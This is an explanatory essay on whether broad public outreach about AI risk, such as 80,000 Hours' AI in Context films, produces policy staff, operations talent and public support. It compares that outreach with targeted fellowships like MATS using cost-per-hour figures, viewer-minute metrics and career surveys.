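# Broad outreach on AI risk as a source of policy staff, operations talent and public support

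## What broad outreach on AI risk is and what it is said to produce

AI safety is work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on making AI systems do what their operators intend, policy work on the rules governments set for AI companies, and running the organizations that support both. The career guide *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* (2026), from the advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists paths in security, AI hardware and field-building, which means bringing people, money and organizations into AI safety.

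Broad outreach is communication about AI risk aimed at the general public, through videos, books, podcasts, advertising and campaigns that anyone can join. 80,000 Hours, for example, runs AI in Context, a YouTube channel of long, cinematic films about AI risk. In the New York Times bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, offers online tools that people in Britain and the United States can use to write to their lawmakers.

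Targeted recruitment, by contrast, means finding particular people and training them for AI safety jobs, mainly through courses and competitive fellowships. The fellowship MATS, for example, paired its summer 2026 fellows with experienced researchers for twelve weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing and a budget for computing power. A research hire is a person who takes a job doing AI safety research after contact with either kind of programme. Some of these people would have found the job anyway, so the programme did not necessarily cause the hire. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

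### Why AI safety groups kept away from mass publicity

For most of their history, organizations concerned about advanced AI talked to specialists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest, was founded in 2000. MIRI (2024) described its past work as mostly research, plus outreach to people who might do relevant technical work.

One reason for this was fear of a backlash. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to make AI risk a major priority. He warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Publicizing the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate press coverage, and he thought it already had. That coverage could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion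 of the risks, and Karnofsky hoped these same researchers would work on the problem.

Karnofsky also thought that government regulation of AI at the time would probably do more harm than good, by slowing down useful systems or by driving research underground or abroad. On that view, public pressure for regulation was a drawback of outreach. Many of today's campaigners want that pressure, and some of the disagreement over mass outreach is about whether regulation is desirable.

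The Centre for Effective Altruism raised a more general objection. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and Karnofsky noted in 2016 that most organizations working on AI risk had ties to it. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), the Centre argued for choosing channels by how much of an idea's detail they preserve. This depends on how many ideas the channel has room for, how deeply it can treat them, whether the setting allows people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets useful feedback. A long conversation or a conference of several days does well by these criteria, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails all four.

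The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* recommends local, face-to-face contact and careful research pieces over mass media. The Centre's cautionary example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full version of the idea depends on awkward questions, such as who would have taken the job otherwise and what skills the work builds. Its early promoters took a simple version to the press, and got headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre feared that such publicity would do lasting damage. If publicity makes people aware of an idea without making them like it, the movement may gain followers this year but lose a larger number whom a better account would have won over later.

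Some people inside the movement disagreed. *Revisiting EA's media policy* argued that effective altruists had adopted these habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs, and suggested that the policy had operated unofficially well before 2017.

Outreach on AI risk can also encourage a race to build AI. It has to convey both that AI could become extremely powerful and that building it in a hurry could end badly for everybody, including the builder. The first point is much easier to grasp, and a defence official who remembers only that point may conclude that their own country should build it first.

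### What changed from 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which MIRI reports gained 100 million users within two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide shutdown of such training in an essay that was the most visited page on TIME magazine's site for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

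After that, the public already had a first impression of the subject, so staying silent could no longer protect that impression. Outreach could still improve it or make it worse.

MIRI changed course because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found ordinary people and policymakers more receptive than they expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees for their estimates of the probability of doom. MIRI's stated new aim was to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It did not expect this to work, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Not all its staff agreed. In a footnote to the 2024 strategy, Lisa Thiergart argued that research remained MIRI's real strength, and that technical arguments aimed at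 government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

By September 2026, AI risk had reached national politics. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to ask for such a ban.

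### How research hires became the yardstick

Funders who want to improve the long-run future cannot rerun history to see which grants helped. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of the area, suggested building up the fields of people who work on the problem and tracking how those fields grow. This gave him something to measure, though he acknowledged that he was not sure growing the field was the right strategy.

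In 2016 Karnofsky judged that there was little dedicated technical work relative to the number of open technical questions. One of his main goals was to get more people thinking about the risks, particularly people with strong technical backgrounds, and the grants he planned included fellowships to produce them. He also wanted institutions with policy expertise. A year later, Dewey had a much clearer idea of how to build the technical field than the policy one. University departments of machine learning already contained people with the right skills, so a funder could pay for professors, doctoral students and workshops. Dewey knew of no part of academia where the right people for strategy and policy could be found, and he admitted that his organization was not really sure how to proceed.

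The emphasis on researchers came partly from a judgement about what was scarce and partly from what a funder knew how to pay for. We can infer little from the second reason about how useful a good policy adviser would be.

Fellowship staff can track participants' careers more easily than filmmakers can track viewers' careers. They have a list of participants and can write to everyone on it a year later to ask where they work. MATS reports that it has had 446 fellows over four years, that they have co-authored more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Filmmakers have no such list, and a viewer who takes a job in a senator's office three years later has no reason to tell them.

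Even with a list of names, counting people by the kind of work they do takes some judgement. In a MATS survey of alumni, three said they were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). One of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is partly safety work and partly capabilities work. MATS also concedes, in a job advertisement titled *Impact Analyst*, that its understanding of its own impact is more qualitative than it should be.

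### The argument for counting more than researchers

Defenders of broad outreach say that the usual yardstick is the wrong one for their work. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few viewers can become AI safety researchers, but many can do other useful work. Some can join the policy staff who work on AI rules in legislatures, agencies, think tanks and advocacy groups. Some can join the operations staff who run organizations, such as managers, recruiters and event staff. Others can organize, donate or vote.
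2. Those other roles are short of people.
3. Regulation needs public backing.
4. A count of research hires misses all of this.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has come to support the opening premise. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them" on AI risk. This is much broader than the 2016 emphasis on strong technical backgrounds. People who claim there is a shortage usually also complain that most of the available training prepares people for research, which leaves fewer ways into the field for people who are good at running an office or persuading a committee.

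The premise about regulation differs in that it doesn't require anyone to change jobs. ControlAI says that lawmakers who understand the danger and have public demand behind them can pass national bans on superintelligence and negotiate international agreements modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation. A viewer contributes to that demand just by caring about the issue at the next election. The argument can therefore be half right, since outreach might help to pass a law while supplying hardly any staff, or fill a dozen useful posts without changing public opinion.

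The complaint about measurement is easier to judge when it is written out. The value of a programme is a sum over the kinds of result it has:

value = (number of people) × (share who would not have done it otherwise) × (worth of each), added up over researchers, policy staff, operations staff, organizers, donors and supporters.

Counting only research hires assigns zero value to every other result of outreach. In an invented example, a film produces 5 researchers, 20 policy and operations staff, and 10,000 people who write to a lawmaker, and half of each group would have done the same without it. If a researcher is worth one unit, the researchers add 2.5 units. If each of the other staff is worth half a unit, they add 5. The letter writers add another 5 if a thousand of them are worth one researcher, but only 0.5 if it takes ten thousand. Zero seems a poor estimate for any of these weights,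 but better estimates are still needed, and the total depends heavily on them.

### The case against

Critics of broad outreach can accept the formula but dispute its inputs, starting with the audience. A fellowship spends its money on people chosen from a competitive pool of applicants, while a film reaches anyone who clicks on it. 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) acknowledges that viewers are much less selected than readers of the organization's website, and probably less engaged. The organization's video team wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but is not yet sure how.

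A popular video may bring an organization more applicants without helping it hire a chief of staff. The organization may already have hundreds of applicants but none with ten years' experience whom it can trust with its money and its people. Policy jobs can be similar if a legislator needs an adviser who knows both the committee system and the technology. Some employers would add that deep technical knowledge is useful outside research as well. They find it easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough machine learning to choose between projects. On that view, the research fellowships are already training many of the leaders the field is short of. The fellowships can also take a wider range of people, as MATS did when it added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, so a fair comparison would have to count the policy and operations staff that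 targeted programmes produce.

Critics worry most about public attention, because gaining it could do more harm than good. While an issue is obscure, lawmakers of any party can take advice on it at little political risk. Once it becomes associated with one party's voters, members of the other party have a reason to oppose it, whatever they think of the substance. ControlAI describes itself as strictly non-partisan and briefs lawmakers across the spectrum, but it can't choose who takes up its cause. A bill from Sanders, one of the best-known figures on the American left, could bring in millions of supporters but put off Republicans whose votes a law may need. Also, if campaigners persuade the public that disaster is close and several quiet years follow, people may be harder to persuade when the danger is real.

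Another complaint is that counting every possible benefit of broad outreach makes it hard to say what failure would look like. A fellowship that places nobody has plainly failed, and its funders can close it, but the makers of a film can always point to some shift in the public mood and claim part of the credit.

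## Measure the audience and what it cost

The makers of an outreach programme usually know how much time people spent watching, listening or reading, and what the material cost to make and promote. Someone judging the programme can start by dividing the cost by the time to get the cost per hour of attention. A low cost per hour doesn't prove that the programme did any good, but the higher it is, the more each person reached has to do afterwards to justify it.

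### The price of an hour

80,000 Hours has published detailed figures on the costs and audience of the first two long films on its AI in Context channel. They appear in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* by Chana Messinger (2025), the head of its video team. The first film retells AI 2027, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence within a few years. The second covers an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

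| | AI 2027 film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour, as published | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Total cost ÷ hours watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The division in the last row gives the published price for the first film and a slightly higher one for the second. Messinger reports that the average view covered 29% of the first film and 35% of the second, which one commenter, Mihkel Viires, converted to about 10 and 13.5 minutes. Dividing hours by views gives 9.4 minutes for the first film, close to Viires's figure, but only 9.3 for the second. If 13.5 minutes is right, people watched the second film for about 608,000 hours, at 29 cents an hour. On any of these figures, an hour of viewing cost well under a dollar.

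Messinger's totals probably leave out some costs. 80,000 Hours promoted the first film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and it had spent money on marketing for years to build that list. The totals cover direct costs and about 450 hours of staff time per film, but don't appear to include any share of the newsletter's cost.

The price also depends heavily on luck. Before the first film came out, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. At the same watch time per view, each hour watched would have cost between $20 and $68. The subject probably helped, since Messinger notes that the BBC's video about AI 2027 was also an unusual success. A funder deciding whether to pay for another film should average the cost over several, including any that do poorly. The two films together cost about 18 cents per hour watched, but that is a small sample, and both were hits.

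Messinger also estimates that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are a less selected group than readers, but they are also less likely to have found the organization without the film. At 1/3, three video hours equal one reading hour, so the first film's price per hour rises from $0.11 to $0.33. At 1/300, it rises to $33. The equivalent prices for the second film are $1.17 and $117.

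Messinger says that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the lower end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. As a rough comparison, 80,000 Hours (2025) spent $10.38 million across the whole organization in 2024 and counted 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, or about $18 an hour. The first film, at $33 an hour, would be nearly twice as expensive, and the second, at $117, more than six times as expensive. But the $10.38 million also paid for career advice and a job board, which exist to get people into jobs, and about two thirds of the hours were podcast listening. The $18 is therefore a poor guide to what an hour of reading costs. It seems clear that the hundredfold uncertainty about the value of an hour matters far more than the few cents in dispute over its cost.

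### Weighting the minutes

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025) split that single guess into separate judgements and made them for about ten channels. They had some stake in the answer. Chen works at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, helps allocate its money. Manifund had backed AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for video creators.

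Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which is a minute of watching weighted for who watches and for how faithfully and usefully the video conveys its message. The formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × alignment weight

Dividing by cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator supplied better data. Abramovitch included the makers' time in the cost at a market wage, even if they worked unpaid, and subtracted the channel's income from advertisers and sponsors. By this method the AI 2027 film cost $126,000. Messinger's figure was $160,000, higher almost entirely because Abramovitch had a lower figure for staff time.

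The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world. It is higher for viewers who have more influence, money or talent, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggests that an audience of only the US president might deserve a weight of a billion.

Fidelity covers how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. The baseline is the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video scores 0.5 if you would trade two minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video.

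Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants people to change careers might score a call to change careers at 1, a call to pause AI at 0.5, and a call to build AI as fast as possible at −1.

For Miles's own channel, for example, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. The audience weight was 12, fidelity was 1 by definition, and alignment was apparently also 1, so the final estimate was about 380 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

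In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis, Miles disputed the inputs. (GiveWell rates charities by cost-effectiveness.) YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes for the channel, and Miles's appearances in AI videos on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, added an estimated 97.3 million. The grants came to about $300,000. Miles concluded that Abramovitch had underestimated the cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million cost figure included a rough allowance for the income Miles had given up. Counting all the minutes gives about 1,700 per dollar if we keep the $1 million, or about 5,700 if we count only the grants. For the same channel and weights, the highest figure is fifteen times the lowest.

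Abramovitch found that good channels delivered roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, were near the top, and he thought well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips. He estimated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of attention through YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes if you pay people the average world wage to watch. Those minutes are unweighted, so they are best compared with the films' unweighted minutes, which by Messinger's figures were 525 per dollar for the AI 2027 film and 144 for the Grok film.

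Another commenter, Michael Dickens, re-ranked the channels without the quality weights. The first column of figures below shows views per dollar. The second shows the geometric mean of a channel's views per dollar and minutes per dollar, each relative to the average for all ten channels.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
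| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

AI in Context ranks high in both columns, while Trazzi's TikTok account drops from first to fifth when minutes also count. Rational Animations ranks low because it had spent about $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than all the others combined.

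Some of the data behind the table was wrong. Trazzi, who also runs The Inside View, showed that the TikTok clips had delivered 160 minutes per dollar, not the 18 Abramovitch estimated. He also pointed out that the views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole channel, which had about 17 million views, while the podcast had roughly 1 million.

Even with perfect data, a ranking of existing channels is a weak guide to what new money would buy. It leaves out creators who gave up, and it doesn't count the future growth of young channels, as the host of Doom Debates complained. Abramovitch refused to include forecast growth because every creator would argue for a generous forecast. He also acknowledged that he was measuring average cost-effectiveness, while a funder needs to know the effect of the next dollar. Mox, the San Francisco workspace that planned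 to host the fellowship, promoted it with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, though twenty newcomers may not do as well as channels that people had already heard of.

### Whose attention counts

The audience weight affects which channels look good more than any other part of the formula, and Abramovitch based it largely on an informal survey. He asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Almost all of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox and at a local social event, and he acknowledged that this skewed the answers towards San Francisco and AI safety.

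Trazzi also pointed out that the survey only suggests that people in and around AI safety tend to watch Miles. To justify a high weight for Miles's audience, we would need to know how many of his viewers are likely to enter AI safety. Abramovitch defended the weight by pointing out that much of the audience comes from Computerphile, whose viewers tend to be young and interested in science. He also noted that trading firms pay millions to advertise on mathematics channels with fairly small audiences because they want to hire a few of the viewers.

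That comparison makes sense if the aim is recruitment. Abramovitch had considered weighting people by income, which would put the average American at about 7, but he cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than about reaching a mid-level property developer in Miami. A campaign that wants votes for AI regulation might well prefer the developer, especially if the student isn't a US citizen.

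Suppose two channels each spend $100,000, and their viewers watch for the same length of time. A technical channel reaches 100,000 people, of whom one in 2,000 could become a safety researcher. A popular channel reaches 5 million, of whom one in 200,000 could. The technical channel reaches 50 potential researchers and the popular one 25, so weighting by research hires favours the technical channel by two to one. If 40% of each audience votes in the relevant country, the technical channel reaches 40,000 voters and the popular one 2 million, so weighting by votes favours the popular channel by fifty to one. These numbers are invented, but the ranking would flip for any pair of channels in which the larger audience is so much less specialized that it includes fewer potential researchers.

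80,000 Hours (2026) weights its audience much as a recruiter would, aiming at students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to its way of thinking. It assumes that a small number of people often have most of the impact in the most important fields. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. The results generally met or beat its expectations, but it cut back in 2025 because the ads were not attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. A group that wanted to reach voters might have kept buying the same ads.

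To compare recruits with voters, an evaluator needs to know how many voters are worth one recruit, and people have only guessed at the number. One commenter on *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* tentatively suggested that 10,000 people who consider AI safety when they vote might be worth about as much as one more person working on it full time. At that rate, the AI 2027 film would be worth 890 full-time workers if every view had produced such a voter, or about nine if one view in a hundred had. Nobody knows the right fraction, and viewers who already cared about the issue shouldn't count.

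### The dispute over watch time

Many objections to Abramovitch and Chen's method concern its unit, the viewer-minute. Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, in which case the formula overrates long videos. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the hour-long video produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch answered that he would pick the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it, so he also discounts later minutes, but not by much.

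Dickens proposed counting the logarithm of the minutes each person watches. An hour would then count about six times as much as two minutes, rather than thirty times as much, as in the original formula. This is hard to apply because creators can't see how long each person has watched.

Advertising rates give some evidence of what a view is worth, since advertisers have money at stake. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length earned less than twice as much per view. Spartz valued short-form views at 10 to 100 times less than long-form views, and he avoids making short clips because their creators have so little influence over what viewers do. However, advertisers are paying for sales, and a short clip that sells nothing could still make AI risk more familiar to a voter. One commenter argued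 that much of a clip's value comes from this familiarity, since the platform will then show the same person more videos on the subject.

Views aren't clearly a better measure than minutes. YouTube has changed how it counts views on some videos to be more like TikTok, according to Global Strategy Group's *The L@B Report*. View counts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

A more basic complaint is that minutes and views are not the end goal. One reader of the forum version compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out, when the point is to prevent malaria. Trazzi gave an example of a difference that a ranking by watch time would miss. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives, and about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails. ControlAI's staff told Trazzi that a collaboration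 with the much larger Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails.

Another commenter, who makes interactive training videos, objected that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds. At the start and end of that commenter's workshops, participants say how important they think the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10% to about 40%. Participants answer minutes after a lesson, so the change may not last, but watch time doesn't measure even short-term changes of opinion.

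Abramovitch accepted much of this. He agreed that funders want thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, and he called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement. He defended the measure by arguing that people seldom act on a video of under a minute, and that a major career change often follows one to three years of contact with the ideas. He also said the analysis was a first pass that shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

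A funder can use watch time to spot a programme that pays far too much for its audience, or to choose between two similar films aimed at similar people. Watch time can't settle whether a technical lecture is better than a clip for the general public, because the answer depends almost entirely on the weights.

### Who watches, and what they do next

Messinger says the team tracks views and hours but doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. When a commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating for, Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team had no end metric yet. He called this its biggest open question and hoped for more clarity within the next quarter or two.

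80,000 Hours' publications since then leave the question open. Its *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports that the Grok video had passed three million views and that the film team had doubled to four people. For the job board, the same update reports an outcome. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements. A later post, *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, describes testing dozens of preview images per film to see which gets people to click, with results that settle after about six hours. Learning whether any of those people later changed jobs takes years and a different method, such as asking people who already work in AI safety what brought them there.

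## Trace careers back to the outreach

To find out whether a film or book led people into AI safety jobs, researchers can follow its audience over time and see who takes such a job, or they can ask people already in those jobs what brought them there.

### Following the audience forward

Even when the audience is small, people soon become hard to trace. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes an article about AI safety that was shown 118,000 times in twelve days. The article led to 27 calls with the author, and 13 people filled in a form asking for advice. The author had also pointed readers to 80,000 Hours and to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, but didn't know how many went, and recommends using link tracking.

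Link tracking can show who clicked, but a film may also lead someone who never clicked to look for a course a year later. The bigger difficulty is that career changes are rare. Suppose one viewer in a million changes career because of a film. (The rate is invented, but seems a reasonable order of magnitude.) The AI 2027 film had 8.9 million views, so if each view was a different person, about nine people would have changed career, at a cost of roughly $18,000 each. That could be a bargain, but 80,000 Hours would struggle to confirm it. To have a 95% chance of reaching even one of the nine, it would have to survey about 2.5 million viewers picked at random. Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to which films work best, because a film that produces nine career changes on average could easily produce four or fifteen by luck.

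Evaluators can get further by looking at an earlier step, when people are interested in the field but don't yet work in it. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organizer estimated from the timing of the responses that half of them came from Robert Miles's audience. This method takes little effort and is fairly convincing, since a burst of responses just after a YouTuber mentions a survey probably came from that channel. The estimate indicates that Miles's viewers were a large share of the people interested enough to fill in a form, but it doesn't measure how many of them got jobs.

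Careers are hard to trace even for a service that deals directly with vacancies. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found positions in 2024 through its job board, but thought the true number might be up to three times as high. The job board may therefore be missing up to two thirds of its placements, and a film-maker would probably fail to trace nearly all the careers their film led to.

### Asking people who already have the jobs

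Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 that started with people's careers and traced them back to outreach. The 2020 survey covered people who did or might do "longtermist priority work", which mostly meant work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to recommend people with especially valuable careers who had come to their attention since mid-2017. It invited 242 people, and 217 completed a questionnaire that took about three hours.

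To measure influence, Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list anything since their early teens that had helped them do more good than their peers, and to choose the four factors that had helped most. Respondents then rated 34 named organizations, written works and meeting places. Each earned 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same number of points for corresponding levels of harm. Finally, respondents picked the three of the 34 that had done them the most good.

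Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, reports that organizations received 60–70% of the credit among the 34, books, blogs and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. When only respondents' top four factors were counted, and conversations with particular people were included, the split was roughly 40% for organizations, 30% for people, 15% for content and 10% for groups. These categories made up only 38% of the factors listed, since many respondents named things like a supportive family, so content was about 6% of all top-four factors.

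That figure is probably too low for media as a whole, because 80,000 Hours counts as an organization. Open Philanthropy found that everyone in the 80,000 Hours category had first met these ideas through its website. Some individual writers did as well as whole organizations, notably Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organizations, and promising newcomers. A member of the Coefficient Giving team that ran the survey published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The table shows how many people named each influence among their top four without being shown a list.

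| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
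| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

The six authors together received 101 mentions, and the course and MATS received 11, though the comparison is a little unfair to MATS, which was then very new. The difference suggests that writing open to anybody has brought many people into the field, although much of that writing was about ethics or clear thinking rather than AI. The published list has no entry for a video channel or a podcast, so any influence of the 80,000 Hours podcast is presumably included in the 80,000 Hours figure. The list is therefore better evidence for the influence of books and blogs than for that of films.

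The grantmaker who wrote the post also warns that content is "fairly heavy-tailed", meaning a few works have enormous influence and most reach hardly anyone. In the grantmaker's experience, courses and events are safer because they can change careers without being exceptionally good.

Neither survey shows whether broad outreach is better at producing policy and operations staff than at producing researchers. Open Philanthropy sorted its 2020 respondents by the type of work they seemed likely to do, but its published results on influence combine all respondents, as does the 2023 table. The only evidence is anecdotal. Rachel Weinberg, who decided against research and went on to found The Curve, a conference about AI, credits friends and helping to run an earlier event. Aric Floyd, who presents the AI in Context films, mainly credits personal invitations and a workshop. Both accounts come from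 *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, whose author admits to choosing them selectively.

### What the surveys leave out

People's answers depend on how the question is asked. In the 2020 results, local and student groups came first or tied for first when respondents named influences unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list. Open Philanthropy checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by naming one influence among their top factors, then ranking a different one above it when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy also warned that people may remember their younger selves as closer to their present views than they really were. Someone who now works on AI policy may remember a film as a turning point, or forget it because a later fellowship seems more respectable.

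The sample leaves out people who never took a job in the field. Rose describes the 2020 results as mostly success stories, with little on people who started towards the field and turned away. If a frightening film put off a hundred good candidates and attracted ten, a survey like this would include only the ten.

The way the funder found its respondents probably also skewed the results towards groups and conferences. Advisers recommended people they knew, and they were more likely to know someone who had been to several conferences than someone who watched a video in Ohio and joined a state agency. In 2023, some names came from organizations that run recruitment programmes. That may have inflated one of the survey's headline results, that 60% of respondents named a programme or organization the funder's own team supported.

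The most serious problem in judging today's films is the delay before their effects show. Half of the 2020 respondents had first met the ideas by 2015, and Open Philanthropy estimated that people usually took two to four years to come to its advisers' notice. Podcasts, for example, were the first contact for only about 2% of respondents to the careers survey. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey of effective altruists, found that podcasts were the first contact for 15.2% of people who had become involved that year, most of whom named Sam Harris's podcast. A funder who relied on the careers survey alone would have dismissed podcasts just as their influence was growing.

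The 2023 survey mainly picked up influences from 2020 to 2022, before the public campaigns on AI risk. AI in Context launched in July 2025, so on the earlier estimate its recruits would become visible between 2027 and 2029. They may appear sooner, since in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, its author says that people often go from getting involved to doing useful work in under a year.

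Newer evidence comes from a different population, effective altruists. 80,000 Hours reports that in the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Before 2023, many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks people now more often come to AI safety directly, so surveys of effective altruists are becoming a worse guide to who enters the field and why. Both of Coefficient Giving's surveys are best read as evidence about earlier cohorts.

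### First contact and decisive contact

People surveyed about where they first heard of AI safety will tend to name mass media. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that films, podcasts and the like are "often someone's first introduction to the topic". If the survey question is instead what made the difference to their career, they will tend to name whatever came just before the job.

In a hypothetical case, an economics graduate watches a film about AI risk. Six months later she takes an online course, where she learns that governments hire people to work on the problem. The following year she wins a policy fellowship that places her in a senator's office, and the office keeps her on. She says the fellowship was decisive. When asked to guess, she puts her chance of ending up in a similar job at 40% without the film, 70% without the course and 50% without the fellowship.

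| Rule for giving credit | Film | Course | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive contact | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Difference each one made | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The film's share of the credit ranges from none to all, depending on the row, although the story is the same in each. The bottom row correctly adds up to 1.4 careers, because she needed both a way to hear about the problem and a way into government, and taking away either would have reduced her chances a good deal. A funder deciding whether to pay for the film should use the 0.6, but can't add up the claims of all three programmes, because the total would include more careers than there are people.

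Credit for real careers can be just as hard to divide. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. When Coefficient Giving's grantmaker asked him about the most important influences, he talked about grants, MATS, and people who shared his concern. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, which he took part in eight years after receiving the book. Bostrom would get all the credit under a first-contact rule, but MATS would probably get it if credit went to the decisive contact.

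### Why 80,000 Hours cut its advertising

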